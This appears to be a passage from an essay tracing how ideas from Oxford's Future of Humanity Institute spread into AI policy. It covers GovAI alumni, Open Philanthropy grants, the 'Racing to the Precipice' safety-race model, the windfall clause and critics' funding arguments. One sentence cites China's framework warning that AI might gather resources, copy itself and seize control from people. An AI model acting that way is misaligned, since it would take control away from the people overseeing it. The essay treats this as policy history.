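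The best-documented route into policy is through the governance team that left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in drawing up the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. He had been at FHI in 2020, so his role links FHI to the code much more directly than the code's list of dangerous behaviours does. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the verifiable claims report at FHI, became the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

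GovAI also trains people for such jobs. In 2025 it received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships and took 81 people. About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Former fellows and visiting scholars have gone to the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI has also lent staff to the British technology ministry and the OECD.

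None of this work counts as FHI's under the affiliation rule, because GovAI did it after leaving Oxford. FHI can claim credit for hiring some of these people early and giving them time to learn the subject. It is hard to say how much that mattered. Someone as able as Leung might have reached government anyway, but in 2017 there were very few other places where a young researcher could work full time on AI governance.

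FHI also had long-standing links with AI companies. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, spoke at the institute's first AI conference in 2011, and the two organisations later worked together on technical safety. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report, went on to co-found Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive (Fortune, 2026). But both were already at OpenAI when they worked on the report, and Amodei had published on AI safety before the Oxford workshop. Their co-authorship shows that FHI could bring such people together, but it is not evidence that they learned their views from the institute.

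### Who paid

Between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of FHI's money came from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin's donation had created. The insurer Amlin gave 20%, and private donors gave the rest. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, then became the largest funder by far.

Open Philanthropy's first major grant to FHI, in March 2017, was £1.6 million, at a time when FHI spent about £1 million a year. Most of it went into reserves, so that FHI could offer people jobs without waiting for its next grant. The second, in July 2018, was worth up to £13.4 million over three years by Open Philanthropy's figures (Sandberg gives £13.3 million). Part of the total depended on successful hiring, according to the page announcing the award, *Future of Humanity Institute*. The money was for biosecurity, a training programme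 for young researchers and the governance team, among other things. A large part of it was still unspent at the end because the Faculty of Philosophy limited and then froze hiring.

Open Philanthropy could have paid for the spread of these ideas, but it cannot have paid for the invention of most of them, because Bostrom had published four of the five before 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) gives the reasons for the first grant and praises *Superintelligence* as the best strategic analysis of AI risk up to then. It also lists doubts, namely that FHI had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy, and that much of its most important work came from Bostrom, whose salary was already covered.

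The same page shows how few people were involved. Nick Beckstead investigated both grants for the foundation. Three years before the first grant, he and Ord had written the chapter that put Bostrom's definition of existential risk into a British government publication. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also funds GovAI, which spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly as much in one year as the $12.3 million the foundation had committed to FHI under the 2018 award.

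### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Two other FHI products are a useful check because they had the same people and funding. The first is a model of AI races, published as a technical report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

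Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

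When there are two teams and both e and µ equal 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. The report's formulas for the other cases give the following risks when µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
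| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and in most cases so does adding teams. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to move faster, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and his co-authors call this an information hazard.

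Researchers still use the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it when discussing how the United States and China might neglect safety to get ahead of each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and that they also reacted to their opponent's last move. This fits the idea that weak teams take risks, although participants in a laboratory game do not risk losing a company.

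Later work gives less support to the result about information. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by GovAI, re-examines the same three cases and also considers how much a small lead matters. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that complete openness could slow a race. If every company publishes its discoveries immediately, nobody can get ahead, and each faces all the danger its own research adds. This is compatible with the 2013 result because the two concern different information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but keep their methods secret, so they can still win. A government that published companies' capability scores would create conditions closer to the 2013 model than to Gan's.

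In Gan's model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that beats human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. These numbers depend on assumptions, and the 18 months and the 75% are inputs borrowed from a scenario, so the useful result is the difference the rule makes. Gan also considers the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company gains as much from hurrying as before.

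The same is true of the AI laws in California, Illinois and the EU, none of which tries to slow developers down or reduce their number. *Racing to the Precipice* had suggested merging teams and building trust between them. Politicians talked about arms races long before the paper came out in 2013, and when they talk about an AI race, as they constantly do, they often mean that their country should develop AI faster.

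### A promise to share the winnings

The second check is the windfall clause. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise, before they know who will succeed, to give away a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* traces the idea to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. All six authors worked under the name of FHI's governance centre, and the lead author gave an OpenAI email address.

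Such a promise costs a company little if made early. If a company pledges 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of world GDP, now about $1.1 trillion, it pays nothing until its profits pass that level. If it makes $2 trillion in a year, it owes about $180 billion. Sharing might also make the race safer, because losing would be less bad. If sharing halved the enmity between two teams that know each other's strength, the risk in the 2013 model would fall from 67% to 42%.

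No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause, but some have made related offers. In October 2026, ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if stockholders approved. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the company had been valued at close to $1 trillion, which would make the stake worth almost $50 billion. In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay returns directly to people. It has also reportedly offered the US government a stake of 1 to 5% to start such a fund (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*).

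Anthropic's pledge goes further than a windfall clause because it doesn't depend on enormous profits, but it also falls short of one. The fund is a limited-liability company within Anthropic, with fewer disclosure rules than a charitable foundation, and nobody outside the company yet knows who will benefit. One accounting professor told reporters that the announcement reflected an intention rather than an act. If the chief executive of the company that wins the AI race decides who gets the money, winning brings even more power, and rivals may mind losing just as much.

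There is little sign that FHI caused these offers. O'Keefe's job gave the idea a direct path into OpenAI, but OpenAI had already capped its investors' returns and promised the surplus to its nonprofit in 2019. Rich founders were giving away shares long before that. Those who still use the phrase are mostly researchers and campaigners, and they use it in a new form. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, has a project called the Windfall Trust. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) uses that name for a trust on behalf of everyone alive and cites the 2020 report.

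### Why some ideas did better

One possible explanation is that categories spread more easily than recommendations. A government can make "malicious use" a chapter heading, or declare that it faces "existential risks", without promising to do anything. "Differential technological development" and "windfall clause" both contain recommendations, and neither has become an official term. The vulnerable world hypothesis comes with remedies that almost no politician would defend in public.

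This explanation works fairly well for the terms policymakers adopted. The main exception is "information hazard", a category that legislators have mostly ignored, perhaps because research policy already had "dual-use research of concern". The explanation fails for the actions governments took, because the verifiable claims report consists largely of recommendations, and governments have acted on more of it than on any of Bostrom's papers.

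Another explanation is that joint reports do better than philosophy by a single author. The 2018 and 2020 reports and the vulnerable world hypothesis fit this explanation, but two other cases don't. The term that spread most widely came from a single-author paper in 2002, and the windfall clause had six authors but no signatories. The range of institutions may matter more than the number of authors. The 2018 and 2020 reports had authors from many institutions, so each already had readers in companies, universities and campaign groups, while the windfall clause's authors all worked at one institution.

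Another possible explanation is that governments adopt what some profession already knows how to do. Auditors, red teams, incident databases and DNA screening all existed before anyone at FHI recommended them for AI or biology. Nobody had experience of merging rival AI companies, watching the whole population or slowing down one branch of science while speeding up another. This explanation fits the cases better than the other two, but it is easy to find a pattern in nine cases after seeing how they turned out. The sample is also biased towards ideas that succeeded. Sandberg's list of FHI concepts includes astronomical waste and grand futures, which have had no visible effect on any law.

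### Network or relevance?

Critics attribute the spread of FHI's ideas to a funder's influence. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics worried that one foundation, with close ties to some AI companies, was steering Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms.

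Two academic papers from 2024 take the criticism further. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that uses web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions to produce its own knowledge and recruit members, then places those members in industry, universities and policy organisations. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, trace the wish to build human-level AI, and much of the talk about its dangers, to a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism and longtermism. They connect this family to eugenics.

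Defenders reply that officials became interested when the technology made the ideas relevant. Sandberg thinks progress in machine learning partly vindicated FHI's early attention to AI, and adds that the pandemic made global risks far more prominent for decision-makers. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for advice from companies and governments, which is consistent with officials looking for help.

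The dates support both sides. FHI's definition of existential risk appeared in a 2014 British government publication, one of whose authors had personal ties to the institute. At the time, AI could do little that would concern ministers. Congress defined the term in a law of December 2022, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the release can hardly explain the definition. Most official texts on loss of control, red teaming and misuse came later, and relevance explains them much better.

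All the ideas had roughly the same network and, after 2017, the same main funder. If money and contacts were enough, differential technological development and the windfall clause should have done about as well as audits. The critics' account therefore cannot explain which ideas succeeded. It may still explain why the whole subject got more attention than others, such as the working conditions of people who label training data.

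China provides another comparison, since no American foundation places fellows in its ministries. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 warns that AI might one day gather resources for itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. Chinese officials evidently took this seriously without funded advisers, but they still needed the idea, and the list closely resembles the goals in Bostrom's 2012 paper and Omohundro's earlier work.

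No published citation or text-analysis study seems to separate the two explanations. Researchers could compare bills and letters from congressional offices before and after a funded fellow arrived with those from similar offices that had none. The critics would have strong evidence if only the offices with fellows began to write about extinction, and the defenders would if all the offices did so in the months after ChatGPT's release. Researchers could also search successive drafts of laws for unusual wording, such as the definition of a red team that the 2020 report and the 2023 executive order share.

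The controversy over Bostrom's racist 1996 email seems to have made little difference to officials. Governments still used ideas linked to FHI in the Bletchley Declaration, the UN pact and the EU code of practice, all of which came after he published the email in January 2023. Some officials may have avoided citing him, but by then most of them were using terms such as "loss of control" that nobody associates with one person. The controversy had more effect on the academic argument, where Gebru and Torres treat the email as evidence for the connection they draw with eugenics.
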